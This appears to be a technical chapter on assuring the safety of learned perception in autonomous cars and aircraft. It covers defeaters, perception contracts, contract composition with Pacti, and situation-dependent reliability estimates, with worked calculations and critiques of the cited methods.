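### Assurance claim points

Developers can also examine doubts without turning them into a single number. Burton and Herd describe a 2011 method that separates the safety argument from the argument for having confidence in it. The two arguments connect at assurance claim points, which are marks on the safety-case diagram. Each identifies an assertion that needs its own justification. The assertion may concern the context, the evidence (called a "solution" in the notation) or an inference from one claim to another.

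The traffic-sign argument would need at least one of each:

| Assertion | A doubt to examine |
|---|---|
| Context | The specified weather may not match the weather on the motorways where the car drives |
| Evidence | The 510 test images may show only a few physical signs |
| Inference | High recall on single images may not mean that the driver gets control in time |

For each assertion, the developers must explain why it is probably true, identify the remaining uncertainties, and show why these are too small to cause concern. More test images would reduce the second doubt but not the third. Assessing the doubts separately prevents strong evidence on one point from hiding a gap in another, as it did in the example with 21 hazards.

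However, this method does not show how much risk remains overall. Reviewers may disagree about whether an uncertainty is small enough, and they have no common scale for comparing a doubt about the weather with one about the driver's reaction time. Burton and Herd note that quantified methods also have this problem, because their input values can depend on subjective judgement.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or its support might be wrong. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as developers eliminate defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim can't be true. If the claim is that the car notices every construction site, a rebutting defeater would be a lorry that hides the sign until the car has passed it. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt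 the evidence, such as that some of the test labels may be wrong.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that engineers search for defeaters, or flaws in an argument, as deliberately as they search for hazards in a system. It also recommends asking how far the evidence would also support the opposite claim, to guard against confirmation bias. For instance, developers would expect a recall of 98 per cent on clear images whether or not the recogniser works in fog, so that result is no evidence that it does.

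Developers should keep a record of a defeater even after they have dealt with it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes how to expand a doubt into a smaller argument that confirms or refutes it, and this argument can have defeaters of its own. In the traffic-sign case, "nothing switches the function off when the camera fails" would remain on the diagram as an open defeater until someone provided evidence against it. A reviewer would be less likely to overlook that than an uncertainty of 0.092.

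An unquantified defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. That is too crude for a doubt such as "a few of the labels may be wrong", so several researchers have tried to include defeaters in confidence calculations. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for writing such calculations and checks them against twelve rules for how defeaters should affect confidence. The check is necessary because users can write their own formulas, which might not treat a defeater as a reason for doubt.

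*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) adds defeaters to arguments built from opinions and introduces two operators, a "skeptical challenger" and a "refuting challenger". Herd and Heinemann use the refuting challenger to turn belief in a claim into disbelief while leaving its uncertainty unchanged. The stronger the belief in the defeater, the more belief the claim loses.

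Herd and Heinemann apply this operator to their traffic-cone detector. A monitor checks the detector's output in a simulator, ten images at a time, and records a violation for each image in which the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Suppose the monitor records one violation in ten images. Adding these ten results to the counts from the detector's original test would leave the belief in its performance at about 0.956. If the refuting operator removes belief in proportion to the belief in a violation, which is 1/12 here, it lowers the figure to about 0.88.

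Herd and Heinemann made the reaction this strong so that a violation would reduce confidence immediately, even after thousands of successes. The resulting figure is useful as an alarm, but it is no longer an estimate of how often the detector finds cones. Developers who need that estimate for a safety case also have to keep the ordinary counts.

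## Proofs that connect a component's guarantee to system safety

Confidence in a guarantee is useful only if the guarantee is strong enough to prevent the hazard. For the pedestrian detector, a formula for stopping distance was enough to check this, because the car only had to brake in a straight line. A car that steers by camera is harder to analyse because each estimate of its position affects the steering, and therefore the next camera image. A small error may then fade or grow. Engineers call this a closed loop and can use formal proof to find how much error it tolerates.

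The proof can't cover the camera images, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of how light, weather and road surfaces produce them. Researchers therefore replace the learned component with a condition on its output. They prove that the system is safe whenever the condition holds, and check separately whether the real component meets it.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a function M that gives, for each true state x of the system, the set M(x) of estimates that the perception component may produce. It has to satisfy two conditions:

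- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real component's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe if perception returns any estimate in M(x), however unfavourable.

A simplified car shows how this works. Suppose the car must stay within 1 metre of the lane centre. Its true distance to the left of the centre is y, its estimate of that distance is ŷ, and at each step the controller moves it back by half the estimate. Its next position is y − ŷ/2, which lies between −1 and 1 exactly when:

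2y − 2 ≤ ŷ ≤ 2y + 2

This interval is the loosest contract that keeps the car within its limits. An estimate inside it keeps the car there for one more step, so the car stays there indefinitely if every estimate meets the contract. The allowed error depends on the car's position and the error's direction, which an average error would not show. In the lane centre, the estimate can be wrong by 2 metres either way. At the left limit, where y is 1, it can be 3 metres too high but only 1 metre too low, because a negative estimate would steer the car further out.

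The two conditions conflict. A wider M is easier for the real component to conform to, but makes safety harder to prove.

### Lane keeping with LaneNet

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built such a contract for a simulated electric vehicle. It uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading. The vehicle starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The construction has four steps:

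1. Divide the vehicle's possible states into regions.
2. In each region, compare the estimates with the true values and fit a linear formula for the typical estimate, including any systematic bias.
3. Find the estimate closest to this typical value that would make the controller break the safety condition, and set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance.
4. Replace perception with the contract in the program code for the controller and vehicle model, and check the result with CBMC, a tool that looks for violations in C programs.

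Data determine the centre of each set, but its size depends only on the safety condition. The proof therefore establishes correctness for the vehicle model, and only conformance to the contract remains to be measured. Hsieh and colleagues measured it by sampling states and environments uniformly and counting how often the real estimates fell inside the contract. More than 90 per cent did in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space.

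They warn against treating this share as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the sampled conditions may occur in different proportions in use. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also objects that the method gives no formal bound on how often perception stays within the contract. A low share does not prove that LaneNet is dangerous either, because the safety condition requires that a measure of the vehicle's tracking error not grow at any step, which can rule out estimates from which the vehicle would have recovered.

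### Finding the conditions for a safe landing

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also used data to set the size of the contract, then checked whether the contract was safe. They simulated an aircraft using a camera to land, starting from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes along its approach. The two environmental variables are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

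Their algorithm fits one function to the typical estimate and another to the radius needed to include a chosen share of the samples. They wanted true conformance of at least 90 per cent and allowed one percentage point for sampling error. At 99.9 per cent confidence, this required 91 per cent conformance on about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. (Strictly, the statistical bound applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, the effect is probably small.)

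The algorithm then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates stay within the contract. If some of these positions lie outside the boxes, it splits the set of starting positions, removes lighting conditions with large errors and fits a new contract. If all of them lie outside at some moment, it reports a counterexample.

For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a safe set of lighting conditions after 12 rounds, with 92.4 per cent conformance. The set has an irregular shape because ambient light and sunlight interact. Perception worked poorly when ambient light was very dim or very bright. It also failed in some good ambient light when the sun's glare washed out the runway, but at other settings the sun made up for weak ambient light. An engineer writing the contract's assumptions by hand might have required a minimum brightness and overlooked the glare.

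All 30 simulated landings in the safe conditions succeeded, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions failed. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings of that counterexample failed.

The safety proof applies only if every estimate stays within the contract, but 7.6 per cent of the sampled estimates did not. In the 30 successful landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, and one aircraft left the region the algorithm had calculated as reachable, though it stayed inside the boxes. The proof therefore did not cover all of these landings. Without the proof, 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

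A second case study, of a drone flying through gates, shows that conformance and safety can be only loosely related. Li and colleagues accepted a contract that only 72.4 per cent of estimates met, yet all 20 simulated flights in the permitted conditions were safe. In the excluded conditions, 19 of 20 flights failed. The 27.6 per cent of estimates that fell outside the contract is not a failure rate, because many of them were evidently harmless, though the proof does not identify which.

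*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also combines error bounds from data with formal analysis, and lets the bounds vary with the system's state. Conformal prediction sets a bound that covers a chosen share of new cases, provided they resemble the data used to set it. This makes the statistical claim explicit, but the claim does not cover every case.

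### Correcting perception during driving

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a moving car has only an estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore invert the contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. For each estimate, their system predicts a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the car were in the most dangerous one. For example, if the car ahead could be 15 to 25 metres away, the controller assumes it is 15 metres away.

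They tested this on simulated cars that keep their lane and follow another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but with the real networks, all 45 runs in bad weather ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction prevented 33 of these failures, and runs with it took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

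Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the predicted set always contains the true state. They trace the 12 remaining failures to violations of this condition. Their predictor is a network trained on simulated driving, and in new scenarios its set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases. The corrected car's safety therefore depends on a second learned component, which needs its own evidence.

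The theorem also requires that any action that is safe in a more dangerous state be safe in a less dangerous one. This is plausible for following distance, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It fails for steering if danger is measured by distance from the lane centre, as in the paper's introductory example. A car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge are then in equal danger, but steering right moves the first back towards the centre and takes the second out of its lane.

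### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Perception contracts start from data about a particular component. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead analyse the rest of the system and calculate what it requires of any perception component. Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

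They divide the system into M₁, which contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, which contains the camera and network. If A is an assumption about perception and P is the safety property, the argument has two premises:

1. M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

Together these imply that the whole system satisfies P. An algorithm constructs A so that the first premise is true. It models M₁ as states connected by events and marks every violation of P as an error. It then hides all events except the aircraft's true positions and perception's estimates, and removes every step that could lead to an error. The remaining sequences of positions and estimates form the weakest assumption. Within the model, the system is safe exactly when the perception component meets this assumption.

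To keep the model small, they used three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right. Only a left turn will keep it safe, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left. The probabilities in the table follow from error rates in the model printed in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which treats errors in position and heading as independent:

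| Estimated position and heading | Command | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right; right, straight; or centre, right | Turn left | Safe | 74.3% |
| Centre, straight; right, left; or left, right | Go straight | Leaves the taxiway | 21.4% |
| Centre, left; left, straight; or left, left | Turn right | Turns too far | 4.3% |

The requirement allows some outputs that an ordinary accuracy score would count as mistakes. For instance, the network may wrongly place the aircraft in the centre, provided it gets the heading right. In this position, the network fails even this looser requirement about one time in four.

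Păsăreanu and colleagues prove the first premise for their model, but consider it infeasible to prove the second for the real camera and network. They instead propose a monitor that stops the operation when the estimates violate the assumption. The monitor doesn't need to be given the aircraft's true position. The starting position is known, the estimates determine the commands, and each command has only one result in the model, so the monitor can in effect calculate where the aircraft is.

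This guarantees safety in the model even if every estimate is wrong. But the real aircraft might slip on a wet surface or drift in a crosswind, and the monitor would not detect this. Frequent stops are also a problem, because the probability that the monitor has to intervene approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 positions instead of three, the model of M₁ had 92,709 states, and the algorithm produced an assumption with 301 states in about 82 seconds. The calculation uses no images, so the assumption applies to any network, but the calculation does not show whether any real network could meet it.

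### How contracts compose

Systems with several components need a way to combine the components' contracts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a software tool that calculates the contract for the combined system. One component's guarantee can satisfy the next component's assumption, and the combined contract keeps any assumptions left unsatisfied.

In one of their examples, the first component assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. The second component takes o as its input, assumes that it is at most 1, and guarantees that its own output o′ is at most o. The first guarantee satisfies the second assumption only if i is at most 1. The combined contract is therefore:

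i ≤ 1 ⇒ o′ ≤ i

The combined contract does not mention the internal signal o, so users of the combined system do not need to know about it. The contract also limits i more strictly than the first component's contract does.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to contracts about behaviour over time and tests the extension on an emergency-braking system, using mostly illustrative numbers. A supervisor chooses a speed based on the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. When the obstacle is more than 15 metres away, the supervisor treats the road as clear, and the speed it commands, in metres per second, may be as low as a tenth of the distance in metres. At 18 metres, it may therefore command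 1.8 metres per second, which violates the vehicle's assumption.

The problem appeared only when Pacti composed the two contracts and added the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever the road is clear. The supervisor treats every distance beyond 15 metres as clear, so the combined contract excludes distances between 15 and 20 metres. A car approaching a stationary obstacle has to pass through that range, and its highest permitted speed at 20 metres is 4.5 metres per second, too slow to cross the range within one of the model's one-second steps. The combined contract is logically valid, but an ordinary approach to an obstacle violates its assumptions, so engineers would have to change the supervisor or the vehicle's contract.

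Pacti approximates some of these calculations. The composed contract may therefore guarantee less than the components deliver, and the specification Pacti derives for a missing component may be stricter than necessary. Both errors are conservative, and Narter and colleagues found no unsound result in 16,000 checks on random problems.

For learned components, *ScenicProver* (2025) uses the probability that a whole run of the system satisfies the contract. Adding the failure rates is a cautious way to combine such probabilities. If one component breaks its contract in at most 0.1 per cent of runs of the combined system and another in at most 0.2 per cent, both meet their contracts in at least 99.7 per cent of runs, even if their failures are related.

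### Dividing the system's contract by the controller's

Engineers often know what the whole system must achieve and have a contract for every component except one. The quotient gives the contract for the missing component. If C is the system's contract and C′ is the contract for the existing part, C/C′ is the least demanding contract that completes the system. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) states the defining property, which in Pacti's notation is:

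C′ ∥ X ≤ C if and only if X ≤ C/C′

Here ∥ means composition and ≤ means "refines", so a component with contract X completes the system exactly when X refines the quotient.

The emergency-braking system is a simple example. Suppose the car's speed over the next second must not exceed d − 1 m/s, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The car may exceed the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, so the supervisor must command at most d − 1.5 m/s.

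Incer and colleagues use the same operation to calculate the true positive rate, or recall, that a pedestrian detector needs. A car approaches a crosswalk that may contain a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Let d be the distance to the crosswalk, on a scale from 1 to 10, and let P be the probability that the car satisfies its safety rule for pedestrians. The system's contract requires:

P ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d)

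The controller's contract assumes that the detector's true positive rate T is at least 0.6, and guarantees:

P ≥ 1.58T − 0.622

The controller's guarantee is strong enough if its right-hand side is at least as large as the system's requirement:

1.58T − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d)

T ≥ (1.612 − 0.099d)/1.58 ≈ 1.02 − 0.063d

The detector must also meet the controller's assumption that T is at least 0.6, which is the stricter condition at longer distances:

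| Distance d | Required P | Required true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.198 | 0.600 |

The system's contract is far too weak for a real car. At a distance of 1, it allows the car to break its safety rule 11 per cent of the time, and at a distance of 10 it requires nothing. The quotient can also show when no improvement to the detector would meet a stricter target. If P had to be 0.99 at every distance, the required true positive rate would be 1.02, which is impossible. Even with a perfect detector, the controller's contract guarantees only 0.958, so the developers would need a better controller or a less cautious analysis of the existing one.

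Pacti's division is a proof, but the contracts it uses are based on other evidence. Incer and colleagues derived the controller's formula by calculating P at a sample of detection rates in a Markov chain. The chain uses the detector's average error rates at every step, so it does not represent misses that come in runs. The detector's measured rate also has sampling error.

### Machine-readable safety assertions

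Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* composes test results instead of logical contracts. Each result becomes a "Formal Safety Assertion", a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context in which it holds. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the record to the exact file that the developers tested. When they change or combine components, rules determine the new assertions from the old ones, and software can block a release that does not meet the safety policy.

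Zhao's case study is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80. The rule takes a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000 = 0.92

This figure is sensible for the collection but may not be for the chatbot's answers. If half of all questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents used for the answers is 0.875.

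Another rule gives an ensemble of two models the lower of their robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. This isn't a safe lower bound, although Zhao describes it as conservative. If the two models never make mistakes on the same image, they disagree on 60 per cent of images. If the method for settling disagreements always picks the wrong answer, the ensemble is right on only the other 40 per cent.

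A third kind of rule makes one assertion depend on others. In Zhao's example, the claim that the chatbot is truthful can be valid only if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones. These conditions are not sufficient, because the model that writes the answer can still misstate an accurate document. Contract composition requires a proof that the parts' guarantees together imply the claim about the whole. Zhao's rules don't require one, so "formal" here refers only to the format of the records.

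The format is still useful for keeping evidence up to date. In the case study, the live chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The policy requires an alert at 3 per cent and a return to the previous version above 4 per cent, and the software does both. Zhao acknowledges that the approach works best for evidence that is certain and easy to quantify, and proposes signed expert reviews for the rest.

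### The model and the world

Even a complete proof covers only a mathematical description of the system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) discusses this limit for AI agents that must prove that each action respects a contract before taking it. An agent might prove that its recorded payments stay within a budget while the payment service charges an extra fee. The paper identifies two conditions for the proof to protect people in practice. Fidelity means the recorded state remains a valid description of the world, and adequacy means any world that fits that description and meets the contract is safe.

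In the taxiing example, fidelity means the real aircraft must move as the model predicts, including on a wet taxiway. Adequacy means the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees must be strict enough to prevent accidents. If a parked vehicle stood 5 metres from the centre line, the aircraft could stay within both limits and still hit it.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model to generate the observations that the controller might receive, and calculates sound bounds on where the system can go next. The bounds apply to the learned model's observations, so extending them to the real system requires showing that the real camera and perception produce nothing worse than the model does.

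*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models perception with ranges of probabilities instead of single values, and proves safety for everything within those ranges. The model is valid if the true distribution lies inside the ranges, and a Bayesian calculation estimates how likely this is using data from the place of use. For TaxiNet, for example, the proof might cover any rate of heading errors up to some limit, and images from a particular airport would be used to estimate how likely the network is to stay within that limit there.

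## Guarantees that depend on the operating situation

A limit on perception errors that holds at one airport may not hold at another with different light and markings. A car's detector may find most people on a clear afternoon but miss most of them in fog. CUBICS, a method that Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore gives a component a separate guarantee for each kind of operating condition and updates these guarantees with data from the road.

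### One guarantee per situation

Engineers first describe the operational design domain by a few dimensions, each with a short list of values. For example, rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night) give eight combinations. Each combination is a situation, and the method assumes that the component's failure rate within it is roughly constant.

The earlier contract for a pedestrian detector treated daylight as an assumption that was either true or false, and the contract gave no guarantees at night. CUBICS has separate guarantees for night, and its assumptions are beliefs about which situation the car is in. The system assigns a subjective opinion to each dimension and multiplies these to get an opinion about the eight situations.

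The guarantee for each situation is also an opinion about the probability that the component behaves correctly in that situation. Engineers can examine the eight guarantees separately, for example to decide whether the car may drive on wet, windy nights. They can also use the deduction operator to combine the guarantees into one overall guarantee, weighting each by how often its situation occurs, as in the day and night example.

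### Evidence from shadow mode

Much of the evidence is meant to come from cars on the road. A new detector can run in shadow mode, where it processes real camera images but does not influence the car. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement for controllers, where the new controller logs what it would have done while the existing one acts. It places this stage after simulator tests and before a limited release with safeguards.

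Someone has to establish who was on the road before a log of detections can be used to count successes and failures. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes tests in which a reference perception system observes the same scene. This works well only if the reference system does not share the detector's weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 50 people out of 1,000, and the reference system finds 90 per cent of the people the detector found but only half of those the detector missed. The log will contain 855 successes and 25 failures, so the miss rate will appear to be 2.8 per cent instead of 5.

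Shadow-mode data also depend on how the human driver drives. If the driver slows down early for a pedestrian, the detector gets more images of that pedestrian than it would in an automated car that approached faster.

### The simulation and the road images

Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS in a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with the eight situations above. Each situation had a fixed failure rate, highest on rainy, windy nights, and the method started with almost no information. By the end, all eight estimates were close to the true rates, precise for common situations but still quite uncertain for rare ones.

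This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions are true, because the simulation generated failures exactly as the method assumes. It does not test whether a real detector has a constant failure rate across all dry, calm nights, for example.

For a more realistic test, they trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images tagged with weather and time of day. They tested it on the 10,000 validation images and counted each labelled person as one trial:

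| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall is close to the recall in clear daytime, but recall in fog is much lower. With only 22 cases, the 95 per cent interval for fog at dawn or dusk runs from 0.10 to 0.44, and even its upper end is far below 0.65.

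That interval assumes the 22 cases are independent, which they almost certainly are not. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) counts the images in the same dataset by weather and time of day. Only one image in the validation set is tagged as foggy at dawn or dusk, so all 22 people probably appear in that image. People in a crowd of 22 are likely to be small or partly hidden, and the detector might have missed most of them in sunshine too. The result is a good reason to collect more images of fog, but it is not an estimate of recall in fog.

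The figure for rainy nights is more certain. It comes from up to 286 images, and its interval of 0.53 to 0.63 is below the recall for clear daytime.

The pooled count also looks too high. Becker and colleagues found 12,766 people, including riders, in 9,087 of the 10,000 validation images. For the total to reach 24,650, the other 913 images would have to average about 13 people each. The pooled count may therefore include some people more than once, which would make the estimated uncertainty too small even if the recall is right.

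### Why the combined guarantee is 21 times more uncertain

When Herd and colleagues combined the guarantees for all situations, they got the same recall as the pooled estimate, 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty (0.00174 instead of 0.000081). That uncertainty corresponds to an opinion based on about 1,150 cases instead of 24,650. The combined estimate's 95 per cent interval is 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.647 to 0.659 for the pooled estimate.

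They attribute the difference to situations with little data and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs, and conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. That is true when the estimate is applied to fog, but not when it is used for overall recall, provided the test cases are a fair and independent sample of actual use. The chance of finding a randomly chosen person is then the overall recall, whatever the mixture of situations, and the pooled count already reflects random variation in how often each situation was sampled.

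Most of the extra uncertainty seems to come from dividing the data. A situation with n of the N cases has an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2) and a weight of n/N. Their product is almost exactly 2/N, the uncertainty of the pooled estimate, so ten situations contribute about ten times the pooled uncertainty, however similar they are. In Becker and colleagues' count, the validation set has 24 combinations of weather and time tags, including undefined ones, and Herd and colleagues report increases of 15 to 25 times across four kinds of object. Dividing the same cases by day of the week would make the result about seven times more uncertain without adding any information about the detector.

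Herd and colleagues call the combined guarantee "calibrated", but they did not check whether its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, made this kind of check for other calculations with subjective opinions, comparing each method's predicted and actual errors on a simulated problem with known probabilities. With 100 observations, the standard operators of Subjective Logic predicted a typical error of 0.049, but the actual error was 0.052. A method that tracked how the quantities depend on each other had an actual error of 0.035 and predicted it almost exactly. The operators understated the uncertainty in that problem, whereas the deduction in the road-image study probably overstates it, so developers can't rely on the calculated uncertainty to err on the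 safe side.

The separate guarantees are most useful when the car's future use differs from the test data. For a fleet that meets half its pedestrians in clear daylight and half on rainy nights, the figures in the table give a recall of about 0.62, which developers can't calculate from the pooled estimate.

### When the car misjudges its situation

A car may be unable to tell whether it is driving in rain or only in spray from a lorry. CUBICS handles this with a fractional update, which divides each outcome among the possible situations. If the car assigns a probability of 80 per cent to rain and 20 per cent to spray, a miss adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for spray.

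This seems reasonable, but it gives wrong answers. Suppose a detector fails in 10 per cent of encounters in an easy situation and 50 per cent in a hard one. The two are equally common, and the car identifies the situation correctly 80 per cent of the time. In 1,000 encounters, 500 are really easy. The car labels 400 of these as easy and credits 0.8 of each to the easy record, and it labels 100 as hard and credits 0.2 of each. The easy record therefore receives 340 trials from easy encounters, and the same calculation gives it 160 trials from hard ones:

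| Record | Trials from easy encounters | Trials from hard encounters | Failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 340 | 160 | 34 + 80 = 114 | 0.228 |
| Hard | 160 | 340 | 16 + 170 = 186 | 0.372 |

The hard situation looks safer than it is, with an estimated failure rate of 0.372 instead of 0.5, and the easy one looks more dangerous than it is. The overall failure rate is still correct, at 0.3, so checking the combined guarantee would not reveal the problem. More data would not correct the estimates. After 10,000 encounters, the 95 per cent interval for the hard situation would be narrow, at about 0.36 to 0.39, but would exclude the true rate of 0.5.

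The fractional update is wrong because it ignores the evidence that the outcome provides about the situation. When the car labels an encounter as easy, the probability that the encounter is truly easy and the detector fails is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is hard and the detector fails is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A failure is therefore more likely to have occurred in the hard situation, but the update attributes only a fifth of it to that situation.

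Even crediting each outcome entirely to the likelier situation would do better in this example:

| Reliability of labels | Fractional update: easy, hard | Whole outcomes: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.14, 0.46 | 0.12, 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.18, 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.34 |

Developers who know how reliable the labels are can recover the true failure rates, x for easy encounters and y for hard ones. If the labels are 80 per cent reliable, encounters labelled easy fail at a rate of 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.18, and those labelled hard fail at a rate of 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.42. The solution is x = 0.1 and y = 0.5. To use this correction, developers have to measure the reliability of the labels separately in each situation.

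The fractional update's error is largest for rare situations. If the hard situation made up only 1 per cent of encounters and the car's beliefs reflected this, the update would settle at a failure rate of about 0.11 for that situation. The hard situation would then look almost as safe as the easy one, even though the detector fails half the time in it.

The 5,000-cycle simulation could not reveal this, because the simulated car always identified its situation correctly. Herd and colleagues tested mislabelling in the road-image study by moving up to half of the clear-daytime evidence into the records for snowy nights and for fog at dawn. The snowy-night estimate rose moderately, while even small amounts of misplaced evidence visibly raised the estimate for fog. Under their formulas, moving 42 of the 4,242 clear-daytime cases, or 1 per cent, would double the expected recall in fog from 0.25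 to about 0.5.

They report that uncertainty increases with mislabelling, and conclude that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations without causing false precision. But by their formula, the 42 extra cases would reduce the uncertainty for fog from 0.083 to 0.030, because the formula counts mislabelled cases the same as correctly labelled ones.

Assuming that labels are 80 per cent reliable may be optimistic for some dimensions. In *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the dataset of that name, an image classifier averaged only about 50 to 60 per cent accuracy on weather and scene type. Newer classifiers should do better, and time of day is easier to classify. Becker and colleagues trained a monitor to infer how a vehicle detector was behaving from the detector's internal signals. When they matched the monitor's output to six combinations of road type and time of day, it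 almost never confused day with night, but it identified the right combination for only 32 to 69 per cent of images, depending on the combination.

### Choosing situations and filling them with data

The recall estimate for each situation starts from a prior weighted as two imaginary cases. Herd and colleagues varied the prior's base rate from 0.1 (pessimistic) to 0.9 (optimistic). Expected recall stayed at 0.650 in clear daytime but rose from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn. The prior matters much more when there are fewer cases. The validation images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. With a neutral prior, expected recall for that situation is 0.33, which is higher than the 0.25 for people in fog at dawn. A situation with no data gets 0.5. Ranking situations by expected recall may therefore make untested ones look safer, so developers should also look at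 the uncertainty or use the lower end of the interval.

Herd and colleagues suggest improving the detector where recall is low and uncertainty is small, and testing more where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn in the second group, although its recall of 0.25 is hardly adequate. When recall is both low and uncertain, it is sensible to keep the car out of those conditions until more data are available.

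Collecting that data can take a long time, because the 3/p rule applies to each situation separately. A limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters requires about 3,000 failure-free encounters in a given situation. If that situation arises once in 10,000 encounters, the fleet will need about 30 million encounters in total.

The number of situations also grows quickly as dimensions are added. Ten yes-or-no dimensions give 1,024 situations and twenty give more than a million, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues propose hierarchical or factored models to address this. A factored model might assume, for example, that rain increases the failure rate by the same proportion day and night. Such a model needs far less data, but it would miss a weakness that appears only when two conditions coincide, such as headlight glare on a wet road.

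Multiplying beliefs about separate dimensions has a similar weakness, because it treats them as independent. In the BDD100K validation set, 12 per cent of images are tagged as overcast and 39 per cent as night. If the tags were independent, about 490 images would have both. Becker and colleagues counted 18, probably because annotators can't see clouds in the dark. A car that estimated the two frequencies separately and multiplied them would give overcast nights far too much weight in the combined guarantee.

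Engineers may also divide the operating domain along the wrong dimensions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundaries of a system's operating domain do not always match the boundaries that matter to its learned components. Becker and colleagues found an example when they compared a small vehicle detector's behaviour across conditions. On their scale, two samples from the same condition differed by up to 0.44. Night conditions differed from clear daytime by 1.77 to 2.36, but overcast, rainy and snowy daytime differed from it by only 0.41 to 0.50, hardly more than chance. Daytime city streets and motorways differed by 1.14, compared with at most 0.29 by chance. For this detector, dividing daytime data by road type would be more informative than dividing it by weather.

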